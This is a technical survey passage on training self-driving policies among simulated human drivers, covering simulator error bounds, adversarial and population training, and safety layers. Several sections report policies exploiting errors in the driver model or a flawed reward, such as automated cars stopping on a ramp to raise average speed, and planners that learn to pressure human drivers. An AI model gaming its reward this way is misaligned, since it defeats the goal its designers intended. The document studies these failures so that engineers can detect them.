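Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the Waymo car's caution or trust its braking. They take the entering cars' higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room for them. But a car that enters faster than the one behind it pulls away, so a shorter gap can be just as safe. The measurements are also questionable, because the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres for Waymo cars, which is larger than the median gap at the start. This is impossible if both figures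 measure the same distance in the same events. The two-metre difference is therefore too uncertain to build into a simulator without checking it on other data.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that drivers adapted as automated trucks became more common. When the trucks' share rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the proportion of time participants spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent, because they spent more time behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not detectably change. However, an earlier simulator study they cite found shorter headways as the share of automated vehicles rose.

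Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports significant changes in more than 90 per cent of simulator participants, but they changed in different ways, so the overall size of the effect is unclear. Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in their own data and did not detect any.

None of these results shows how people's behaviour changes over months or years of sharing the road with automated cars. Chen and colleagues' sessions lasted about 65 minutes, and Waymo's public recordings date from when far fewer people had encountered a driverless car. Theoretical predictions conflict. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game theory argument that if a car always yields, everyone else does best by taking the gap. In Chung and colleagues' simulations of repeated lane changes, cooperation increased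 whatever the share of automated cars. But their payoffs came from recorded lane changes, so the result may not hold once drivers have learned how automated cars respond to them.

If people learn to exploit cautious cars, a fixed human model cannot represent this change, because the probability that a driver cuts in would depend on what drivers have come to expect of the policy as well as on the current scene. A cautious policy could perform well among simulated drivers that do not adapt to it, then encounter more and more cut-ins on real roads.

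### What each driving task requires

| Driving task | What the proxy drivers must get right | What the policy may learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing highway traffic | How following drivers amplify speed changes, and how often others enter a wide gap | To keep gaps that other drivers fill, or to expect savings that real followers undo |
| Stopping for lights and hazards | The distance, reaction delay and braking of the driver behind | To brake too sharply, or to avoid stopping when it should |
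| Merging in dense traffic | Which drivers make room, and how they respond to a slow or abrupt entry | To force its way in, or to wait at the end of the ramp |
| Crossing or turning at a junction | Who goes first, which gaps people accept, and how often they break the rules | To pull out in front of people who expect priority, or to trust a green light completely |
| Driving in the same city for years | Local habits, and how people adapt to the car's behaviour | A level of caution that other drivers come to exploit |

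## How a policy exploits errors in the human model

A small error in how often simulated drivers yield can decide whether a merging policy learns to push in or to wait. Suppose pushing into a gap pays 1 if the driver behind yields and −20 if the cars collide, while waiting for a longer gap pays 0.5. If drivers yield with probability $p$, pushing in is worth an average of

$$p - 20(1-p) = 21p - 20$$

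This is more than 0.5 only if drivers yield more than 97.6 per cent of the time.

A policy trained among simulated drivers who yield 99 per cent of the time learns to push in, which gives it an average reward of 0.79 per merge in simulation. If real drivers yield only 90 per cent of the time, pushing in gives an average reward of −1.1 on the road. A policy trained among simulated drivers who yield 95 per cent of the time learns to wait, which is unnecessary if real drivers yield 99 per cent of the time.

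| Simulated drivers yield | What the policy learns | Real return if people yield 90% | Real return if people yield 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | To push in | −1.10 | 0.79 |
| 95% | To wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A policy loses 1.6 per merge by pushing in wrongly and 0.29 by waiting needlessly. How accurate the human model must be depends on how close real behaviour is to the decision threshold. If people yield 97 per cent of the time, a model that overestimates this by only one percentage point leads the policy to learn to push in when it should wait.

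The threshold itself depends on the rewards. If success pays $g$, waiting pays $w$ and a collision costs $c$, pushing in is worthwhile only while the share of drivers who refuse to yield is below

$$\frac{g-w}{g+c}$$

In the earlier merging example, with a collision penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.8 for waiting, the limit was one refusal in ten attempts. Here it is one in 42, and with a collision penalty of 200 it would be one in 402. As the collision penalty grows, the simulation has to model rarer refusals correctly. It takes about 200 observed attempts to distinguish a refusal rate of 1 per cent from the limit of 2.4 per cent, and about 1,800 to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.25 per cent, if the difference must be twice the standard error.

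Drivers are also more likely to yield when the gap is longer. Suppose the probability of yielding passes the 97.6 per cent threshold at gaps of 8 metres for simulated drivers, but only at 12 metres for real ones. The policy then chooses wrongly at gaps of 8 to 12 metres and correctly at all others, even where the model is inaccurate.

### Why training finds the errors

An engineer who checks random scenes from the simulator might seldom see anyone push into a gap of 8 to 12 metres. A policy rewarded for merging quickly would use such gaps at almost every ramp, because they come along sooner than longer ones. Training reinforces whatever raises the return, whether that is a real skill or exploiting an error in the human model. The policy also learns to avoid errors that lower the return.

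A policy can exploit errors in the human model even if the model is right on average. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 manoeuvres that are equally good on a real road, and the simulated value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The manoeuvre that looks best will seem about 0.25 better than it is. The overestimate grows as the search becomes more thorough, reaching about 0.32 with 1,000 manoeuvres.

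Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same objection to judging simulators by their average accuracy. A model can predict 99 per cent of events correctly and still fail at one crucial point that a policy learns to reach again and again. They propose judging a simulator $\hat M$ of the real world $M$ by the largest error in the expected return $V_\pi$ of any policy $\pi$:

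$$\max_{\pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

By this standard, a simulator can leave out anything that does not affect the return. Dann and colleagues give the example of static on a background television. For a merging car, the simulator might be able to leave out the exact speed of a vehicle 300 metres behind. But finding the largest error requires knowing how policies, including dangerous ones, perform in the real world. Dann and colleagues tested their method on continuous control tasks, not on driving.

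### What a small error can cost in the worst case

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. When the rewards themselves are correct, the version that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out to improve is equivalent to

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

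where $V$ is the real return, $\hat V$ is the simulated return, $\gamma$ is the discount and $R$ is the range of the reward at each step. The error $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. If real drivers brake with probability 0.90 and simulated ones with probability 0.91, the distance is 0.01.

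At each step, the simulator assigns at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the wrong outcomes. This error can change the return from the next step onward by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted errors over all future steps multiplies this bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at an error of 1 per cent per step.

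The classical bound is too pessimistic, however, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated futures must still have in common. After $t$ steps, this is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, or 37 per cent after 100 steps in the example. Their bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

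and they construct a case that reaches it exactly.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Approximate look-ahead at ten steps a second | Highest possible return | Classical bound, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Tight bound, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Even the tight bound allows an error of half the possible return over a ten-second horizon. If the vehicle physics is right, $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the individual drivers' action probabilities. Errors of 0.001 for each of ten nearby drivers could therefore add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

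In practice, small errors usually do far less harm than in Lobel and Parr's worst case, where one world gives the full reward forever and the other has a 1 per cent chance at each step of ending all further reward. For a car, that could mean a fatal crash about every ten seconds in reality and none in simulation, which would be obvious. Total variation can also overstate small errors in continuous quantities. A simulator that always places the next car 1 cm too far forward has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the largest possible value, although the error is harmless.

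However, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error across all situations, and recordings cannot be used to measure the error in situations that no human driver entered. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data, plus a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. Human drivers produced the data in traffic recordings, so a low average error is reassuring only for a policy that drives much as they did.

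The policy's loss can be larger than the error in any one return. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal in simulation can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound on that error, because the simulation may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the trained policy's. In the merging example, with people yielding 90 per cent of the time, the simulated value of pushing in is 1.89 too high and the value of waiting is correct, so the policy pushes in and loses 1.6.

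### Influencing drivers on purpose

Optimising against a human model can also work as intended. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that predicts how a nearby driver will respond to each possible action and then chooses the action with the best outcome for the autonomous car:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big)$$

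Here $x$ is the current situation, $u_R$ is the car's action, $R_R$ is its reward and $u_H^*$ is the predicted human response. Unlike a trained policy, the planner searches for an action in the current situation.

The prediction assumes that people drive almost optimally for a reward of their own. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) models this reward as a weighted sum of features such as the distances to lane boundaries and other cars. It estimates the weights from people's behaviour in a driving simulator using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that best explain what someone did.

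Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner merged in front of a person to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make them move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these tactics. When the planner instead treated the person as a moving obstacle, it merged behind them.

Their user study suggests that people responded as the planner intended. The benefit therefore came from a real human response, not from exploiting an error in the model. But the planner would have chosen the same merge even if the predicted braking had been wrong. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners of this kind were starting to make autonomous cars more aggressive, and that people are not perfectly rational.

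The prediction fails, for instance, when the other driver is distracted. Sadigh describes a version that avoids the merge if the other driver seems distracted. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car could also test how a driver would react, for example by inching forward at a junction. This worked much better than estimating the driver's style or attention just by watching.

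### Wrong expectations in a cooking game

More direct evidence about wrong human models comes from outside driving. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and serve onion soup. They trained some agents in self-play and others with a behaviour-cloned model of human players. For testing, they cloned a second human model from a separate set of games.

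The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test model they struggled to match an agent that only imitated human play. The agents trained with a human model did much better. In one kitchen, players had to move around a ring, and the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round. They kept colliding with their partners until the partners gave way.

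Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. This advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Drivers may similarly adapt to an autonomous car that behaves oddly, but the first misunderstanding at a junction can cause a crash, whereas in the game it only delays the cooking.

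A planning algorithm was more sensitive to errors. It performed well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when it used the model cloned from the other set of games. Both models came from the same kind of players in the same kitchens, so the mismatch that caused the loops was modest. However, Carroll and colleagues had removed the randomness from the human models to make planning computationally feasible, which probably made loops more likely.

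Errors in the human model matter less in competitive games such as chess. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a player expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, a player aims for 8 but gets 1 because the partner does not act as expected. Merging in traffic resembles the cooperative game because a collision hurts both drivers.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared learned human models with recorded human games and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. Tests against such models can therefore fail to show how an agent would do with some people. Researchers have continued to include people in their tests of this game. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), for example, had 40 participants.

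### What driving experiments have measured

In their study of spiced self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among replayed human drivers. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent among replayed drivers, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the same policy controlled every car.

In replayed traffic, these specialised policies caused fewer collisions than the spiced policies. A researcher who tested only in replayed traffic would have chosen them, although they were less reliable in unfamiliar traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues take the result as a sign that training with reactive partners that change over time makes a policy more robust. Among replayed drivers, a policy can pass close to another car's path without the risk that the car will swerve or speed up in response.

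The comparison does not prove that the policies exploited a particular error. In the self-play test, the policy had to control the other road users as well as the car it had trained on, which may have been harder. The unfamiliar drivers were also copies of the policy, not people. Distelzweig and colleagues' tests of self-play policies in different kinds of traffic also suggested overfitting to training partners, but they have the same limitation.

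The yellow-light example from Schofield and colleagues shows the error but not its effect on a trained policy. None of these three studies from 2025 and 2026 follows a modelling error from training to an encounter with a human driver.

### When the reward is wrong instead

A policy can also behave badly because its reward is wrong, even if the human model is accurate. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control automated cars at a simulated motorway merge, where the other drivers followed the IDM. The researchers wanted short journey times but rewarded a high average speed.

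Policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks got a higher reward by stopping the automated cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and one more car merging would slow all 21 to 27 m/s. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 keep their speed and the average across all 21 is 28.6 m/s, but the person in the stopped car never arrives.

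More realistic drivers would probably not fix this, since real motorway traffic also moves faster when nobody joins it. An engineer can tell whether the human model or the reward function is at fault by measuring the original reward on a real road. If the policy's reward is much lower there than in simulation, and the sensors and vehicle dynamics are not responsible, the human model is probably wrong. If the reward stays high but the outcome is bad, the reward function is wrong. The policies for Tartu exploited a fault in the reward function when they drove around the end of a red-light line.

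Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in traffic, Covid policy, a video game and insulin treatment. Five of them led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those five the policy's behaviour changed abruptly as the network became larger. A larger network may exploit errors in a human model in the same way, since it can find more complicated ways to raise the return. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

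A cautious reward can partly compensate for a wrong human model. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* includes a penalty for near-collisions in the reward, and describes this as a simple and effective way to deal with the imperfections of its learned driver model. In the merging calculation, a penalty of 0.3 would reduce the simulated value of pushing in from 0.79 to 0.49, so the policy would wait. The penalty would also make it wait if real drivers did yield 99 per cent of the time.

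### Over-caution learned from simulated crashes

Simulated drivers that crash into the autonomous car too often cause the opposite problem. Suppose the policy receives a reward of 1 for stopping at a yellow light and 0.5 for driving through, but −20 instead of 1 if it stops and is hit from behind. If the simulated driver behind fails to brake more than 2.4 per cent of the time, stopping has a lower expected reward than driving through, so the policy learns not to stop.

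A policy learns to avoid actions that make a faulty simulated driver crash into the car. If the crashes happen when the car brakes at a yellow light, the policy learns to drive on, which is less cautious than stopping. If they happen when the car merges from a ramp, the policy learns to wait for a gap so long that no other driver has to react. Schofield and colleagues expect that a policy penalised for the simulator's mistakes may avoid interactions or become overly cautious. Over-caution develops when the false crashes follow particular actions, such as braking or merging. If they were equally likely whatever the car did, they would reduce the reward for every action by about the same amount and would not teach the policy to favour any of them.

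In log replay, a replayed car can hit the policy's car from behind whenever the policy brakes. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward penalises every collision, whoever caused it. Penalising only at-fault collisions would avoid punishing the policy for being hit, but it could encourage reckless driving. In their tests, a collision counts as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving towards it. A car that pushes into a short gap and is hit from behind would not be at fault under this rule, so a policy trained with it could force its way in without penalty. The rule can also blame the policy unfairly, since some at-fault collisions happen when a replayed car cuts in so abruptly that the policy has almost no chance to avoid it.

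Needless waiting is harder to notice on a real road than pushing in. A policy that pushes in too readily will eventually meet drivers who do not yield, and its record will show the hard braking or collisions. When a policy waits, nobody finds out whether the driver behind would have made room. It may have an excellent collision record and still hold up traffic on the ramp, so engineers also need to measure how long it waits and how many usable gaps it lets pass.

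## Training against many possible drivers

Engineers seldom know exactly how often real drivers yield, and a merging policy can fail if the simulated figure is only slightly too high. They can instead train the policy among several types of driver, in the hope that real drivers fall somewhere within that range. Let $V_\pi(d)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ among drivers of type $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of drivers of that type, and let $D$ be the set of types the engineer allows. Training can aim for the best average return (left) or the best return against the worst type (right):

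$$\max_\pi \sum_{d\in D} q_d\,V_\pi(d) \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\,\min_{d\in D} V_\pi(d)$$

The average-case objective requires an estimate of how common each driver type is, while the worst-case objective requires only the set of types. The worst-case result therefore depends heavily on which types are included.

### Three drivers at a merge

The table uses the earlier merge payoffs, with invented shares for three types of driver.

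| Driver type | Share | Yields | Return from pushing in | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 99% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 90% | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 98.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Worst case | | | −1.10 | 0.50 |

A policy trained for the average case pushes in, but it would wait if more than about 20 per cent of drivers were inattentive and the ratio between the other two types stayed the same. A policy trained for the worst case waits even if only one driver in a million is inattentive.

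*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise called conditional value at risk, which averages only over the drivers with whom the policy does worst. In the merge example, pushing in is worth an average of 0.41 with the worst half of drivers, so the policy waits, but 0.63 with the worst 80 per cent, so the policy pushes in.

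For this single decision, the average-case policy acts exactly as it would if every driver yielded 98.6 per cent of the time. Training against varied drivers helps more when the policy can identify which type of driver it has met.

### Randomised driver equations

The simplest way to vary the simulated drivers is to draw new IDM and MOBIL parameters, such as time gap, maximum acceleration, reaction delay and politeness, for each run. The policy does not observe these values. Training is otherwise unchanged, and because its updates average over the draws, it optimizes the average-case objective.

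The way a simulator draws driver parameters affects which traffic conditions a traffic-smoothing controller trains on. Suppose 24 simulated followers each have a maximum acceleration of either 1 or 2 m/s², the two values compared in the earlier stability table. If the simulator chooses a value separately for each car, the differences mostly cancel out and the 55-second wave shrinks in about 99 per cent of runs. If it chooses one value for the whole line, the wave grows by roughly 15 per cent in half the runs and shrinks by a third in the other half. Only the second method regularly trains the controller on both growing and shrinking waves.

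Randomisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to realism. Vinitsky and colleagues varied the friction and mass of simulated robots. This raised a hopping robot's average score from 1,182 to 2,662, but lowered a running robot's from 5,659 to 3,864, even on the range of conditions used in training. The running robot's policy did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Changing the friction range solved the problem.

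Self-play can also randomise drivers by giving them different reward weights, as GIGAFLOW does. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses the same scheme, drawing new weights for every road user in every run. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) vary target speed, vehicle size and how hard each driver can accelerate or brake, and include articulated trucks. They trained one policy for 3 billion steps on synthetic traffic, gradually increasing the traffic density and collision penalties.

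In 512 scenes from exiD, a set of German motorway recordings, 96.3 per cent of the policy's drives reached their goal without causing a collision with another vehicle. The figure was 26.6 per cent for an earlier self-play method trained on the same synthetic traffic, and 43.7 per cent when that method used the new policy's network. Qiu and colleagues' ablations removed parts of the training procedure but kept the variety among drivers, so they do not show how much that variety contributed. The policy also controlled the surrounding vehicles, so the new scenes contained no new drivers.

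### Populations of learned drivers

An engineer can also train several separate driver models and mix them in each scene. *MAPLE* (2026) uses eight planners with different driving styles for the surrounding road users. It adds a reward that increases as the planners' driving differs more on features such as acceleration, time to collision and lane-change timing, which helps keep them from converging on one style. However, the reward favours differences that are safe and within the rules, so such a population is unlikely to include the inattentive driver from the merge example.

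Distelzweig and colleagues tested more directly how policies handle unfamiliar drivers. They trained policies in ordinary self-play for 100 billion steps, counted across all road users. At-fault collisions became very rare among self-play drivers. Among IDM drivers, collisions remained about ten times as common and did not steadily decline, so more training alone did not make the policies robust to different drivers.

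Distelzweig and colleagues used one network with three sets of reward weights to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. In the highly interactive scenes, the self-play planner scored 58.4 among aggressive drivers, 54.1 among normal ones and 44.3 among cautious ones. All five planners they tested did worse among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. One reason is that hesitant cars can block the road. A set of opponents chosen only for aggression would therefore leave out a harder case. None of the planners was trained among all three styles, so the comparison shows the problem more clearly than it shows the benefit of training with varied drivers.

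### Policies that infer the driver's type

Suppose the merging car first edges towards the gap, again at a cost of 0.05. Courteous and ordinary drivers ease off 90 per cent of the time, and inattentive ones 20 per cent. If the driver does not ease off, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{inattentive} \mid \text{no response}) = \frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8 + 0.9\times0.1} \approx 0.47$$

Pushing in is now worth about −0.04, so the car should wait. If the driver does ease off, the probability of inattention falls to 2.4 per cent and pushing in is worth 0.86. Including the penalty for checking, this strategy returns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.71 for pushing in straight away. The worst-case policy still waits without checking, because checking is worth only 0.13 with an inattentive driver.

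A neural network can learn something similar without labels for driver types, but it needs a memory that carries information from one time step to the next, as in a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. Reinforcement learning then trains the network to remember information that helps the policy choose better actions.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines an LSTM with hidden differences between road users. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own dynamics and rewards, and individuals also vary randomly. As in GIGAFLOW, each policy observes only its own road user's parameters.

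The resulting driving policy scored 67.5 out of 100 on the 80 official scenes of InterPlan, a set of difficult scenes with jaywalkers, construction sites and dense lane changes, where the other vehicles follow the IDM. A policy trained in self-play with other vehicles, scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. These results are good evidence for training with a wider range of road users, but they don't show whether the policy had learned to identify driver types, because neither comparison removed its memory.

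### Adversarial drivers

Adversarial training searches for difficult opponents instead of drawing them at random. A second policy, the adversary, receives a reward for making the driving policy fail, and the two train together.

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of transfer. The researchers trained policies to control two cars leading groups of vehicles into a roundabout, while an adversary slightly altered the policies' observations, their accelerations or both. They then ran the policies on 1:25 scale cars at the University of Delaware.

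With IDM cars alone, the average travel time was 23.6 seconds. A policy trained without disturbances averaged 22.8 seconds, and one trained against an adversary that altered both observations and accelerations averaged 22.1. Training with random noise on both made the policy overcautious, and it averaged 25.8 seconds. The fastest policy, trained against an adversary that altered only observations, averaged 21.4 seconds but had 10 crashes in 26 trials. The adversary never controlled the human drivers, and the scale cars that represented them also followed the IDM. The study therefore tested how well the policies tolerated errors in sensing and control, not errors in the model of human drivers.

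Vinitsky and colleagues found that a policy can overfit to a single adversary. They give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north. The robot learns to lean against that wind and may fall over when it stops or changes direction. With $n$ adversaries, each trying to lower the policy's return, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_\pi(\phi_i)$$

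where $\phi_i$ is one adversary's policy. Each run uses one adversary chosen at random.

Policies trained with one adversary often did very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while those trained with three did well. On new combinations of friction, the hopping robot scored 472 when trained without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. The improvement from one to three was much smaller for two other robots, and the hopping robot's score began to fall with more than three. These experiments did not involve traffic, and the policies had no memory for identifying an adversary.

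An adversary that controls other cars could simply ram the policy's car, which would teach it nothing useful. The simplest limit is to restrict the adversary's acceleration and reaction time to ranges measured in people. At Waabi, a company developing self-driving trucks, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, instead limit the adversary through its objective:

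$$R_T = C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,I$$

A "teacher" policy controls some of the cars and tries to make "student" cars collide. $C_{\text{student}}$ is the expected number of student cars that collide. The teacher then takes over the student cars in the same scene, and $C_{\text{teacher}}$ is the number of collisions that remain. The last term, with weight $\beta$, rewards driving that resembles the recordings. A good scene is therefore one that the student fails, the teacher can solve and real drivers could plausibly produce. The adversarial cars move the same way in both attempts, so that the teacher cannot make the scene easier for itself.

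Zhang and colleagues trained student policies on highway recordings and tested them in more than 100 scripted emergencies, including aggressive cut-ins and hard braking. The scripted drivers were not part of the training.

| Training method | Collisions in scripted emergencies | Collisions in ordinary highway scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop imitation | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.4% |
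| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial changes to recordings | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.0% |

This is stronger evidence of tolerance than a test among copies, but engineers wrote the emergencies, and nobody has shown that they resemble the ones people cause. The method is closely related to reinforcement learning but is not a standard form of it, because it calculates gradients directly through the simulator.

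### What the extra tolerance costs

Training against difficult opponents can make a policy too cautious. When Zhang and colleagues no longer required the teacher to be able to solve each scene, collisions in the emergencies fell from 8.8 to 2.1 per cent, but those in ordinary highway scenes rose from zero to 1.75 per cent. The policy had learned to make extreme evasive manoeuvres when none were needed. They also used the teacher's scenes to train complete driving systems that process laser-scanner data. Training on these scenes instead of ordinary highway scenes cut one system's collision rate in the emergencies from 52 per cent to zero, but the system covered 35 per cent less distance on ordinary highways.

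Cautious driving is not always safer. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests among IDM drivers, the cautious style led to collisions slightly more often than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

A worst-case objective can fail to distinguish between actions if the set of drivers includes one the car cannot avoid. If the set in the merge example included a driver who hits the car whether it pushes in or waits, both actions would have a worst-case return of −20, even though their returns differ greatly with every other driver.

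Whatever the objective, training gives no assurance about drivers outside the set. In the example, none of the three types hits a waiting car, so waiting looks completely safe. On a real ramp, the driver behind might be looking over their shoulder at the traffic and hit the waiting car. The worst-case policy would be exposed to this collision because the set contains no such driver. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that *SHRED* has the same limitation, since behaviour that its dynamics and rewards do not capture, such as more complicated right-of-way conventions, may never appear in training.

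### Safety layers

A safety layer is a separate program that checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if a collision seems possible. FollowerStopper was the safety layer in the four-car test on Interstate 24. The layer works even in situations that were not in the policy's training, but it relies on its own assumptions about how people drive.

Suppose a car at speed $v$ follows a leader at speed $v_l$. If the leader brakes at $b_l$ and the car responds after a delay $\rho$ by braking at $b$, the gap must be at least

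$$s_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

for the car to stop behind the leader. With both vehicles at 20 m/s, a delay of half a second and $b = 6$ m/s², the car needs 10 metres if the leader also brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 18 metres. A layer that assumes the lower figure would approve a gap that is too short.

For a merge, the layer must also assume how quickly the driver behind will react and how hard they will brake. If that driver is travelling 5 m/s faster than the merging car, reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s², the gap behind the merging car must be at least 9 metres. With a two-second reaction, it must be 14 metres. If the driver never notices, no gap is long enough unless the merging car speeds up or moves away.

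Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner contains a similar check. A rule-based planner does most of the driving by comparing 15 possible paths. If none is acceptable, the hybrid simulates each of the learned policy's best actions for one second and scores the results. In the difficult scenes with a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, the hybrid scored 56.7, compared with 51.5 for the learned policy alone. In InterPlan, the collision score rose from 90.0 to 97.5 out of 100, but progress along the route fell from 70 to 44 per cent.

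Both parts of the hybrid planner assume that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. If a car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², its predicted position is wrong by 2 metres after one second and by 32 metres after four seconds, which is how far ahead the rule-based planner looks. The prediction also ignores drivers who would slow down to let the autonomous car in, so the planner may reject a merge that would have worked. It also assumes that nobody will change direction, but a layer that allowed for any neighbouring driver to swerve at any moment could never let the car drive alongside another vehicle.

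## Testing whether a policy will transfer

Varied training partners and safety layers both rest on guesses about how people drive. To find out which guesses are wrong, engineers can test a policy with proxy drivers it did not train with, then with people in a driving simulator, on a track, and finally on public roads under supervision. Each test is more realistic and more expensive than the one before, so engineers can afford fewer encounters at each step.

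### Proxy drivers that the policy has not met

More testing with the simulated drivers used in training cannot reveal that the model of human driving is wrong. In the earlier merge example, a million more merges among drivers who yield 99 per cent of the time would still make pushing in look like a good strategy, even if real drivers yield far less often.

Testing a policy among different simulated drivers can show that it relies on the habits of the drivers it trained with. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, found a possible case in CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning among IDM cars in nuPlan. (CaRL is unrelated to *CARL*, the traffic-smoothing study.) When they replaced the IDM cars with SMART drivers, CaRL's score on nuPlan's standard scenes fell only from 93 to 90 out of 100, but its score on ten lane-change scenes with dense traffic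 fell from 66 to 29. Each of these ten scenes adds at most 10 points to the average, so CaRL must have done worse in at least four of them.

Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to its training traffic. But planners trained only to imitate recordings also did much worse in the same scenes, and the scores of two of them dropped from 61 to zero. Lane changes are often impossible in such dense SMART traffic, which probably explains part of the fall. In light and medium traffic, CaRL's score rose.

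Test drivers that the policy did not train with cannot reveal an error that they share with the training drivers. For example, two models fitted to the same recordings may both lack drivers who refuse to make room. Test drivers should therefore come from different data and methods, as in the spiced self-play tests, which placed the policy among copies of itself, replayed human drivers and cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The test also stops being fair if engineers keep adjusting the policy until it passes.

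### How the traffic changes a planner's score

The nuPlan benchmark runs 15-second scenes that start from recorded traffic. Its score combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, the other vehicles can repeat their recorded movements or follow the IDM.

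Hagedorn and colleagues compared 13 planners on 1,090 scenes. They took the scores for replayed traffic from earlier papers and ran the other tests themselves.

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
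| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Recorded human path | None | 94 | 80 | 76 |

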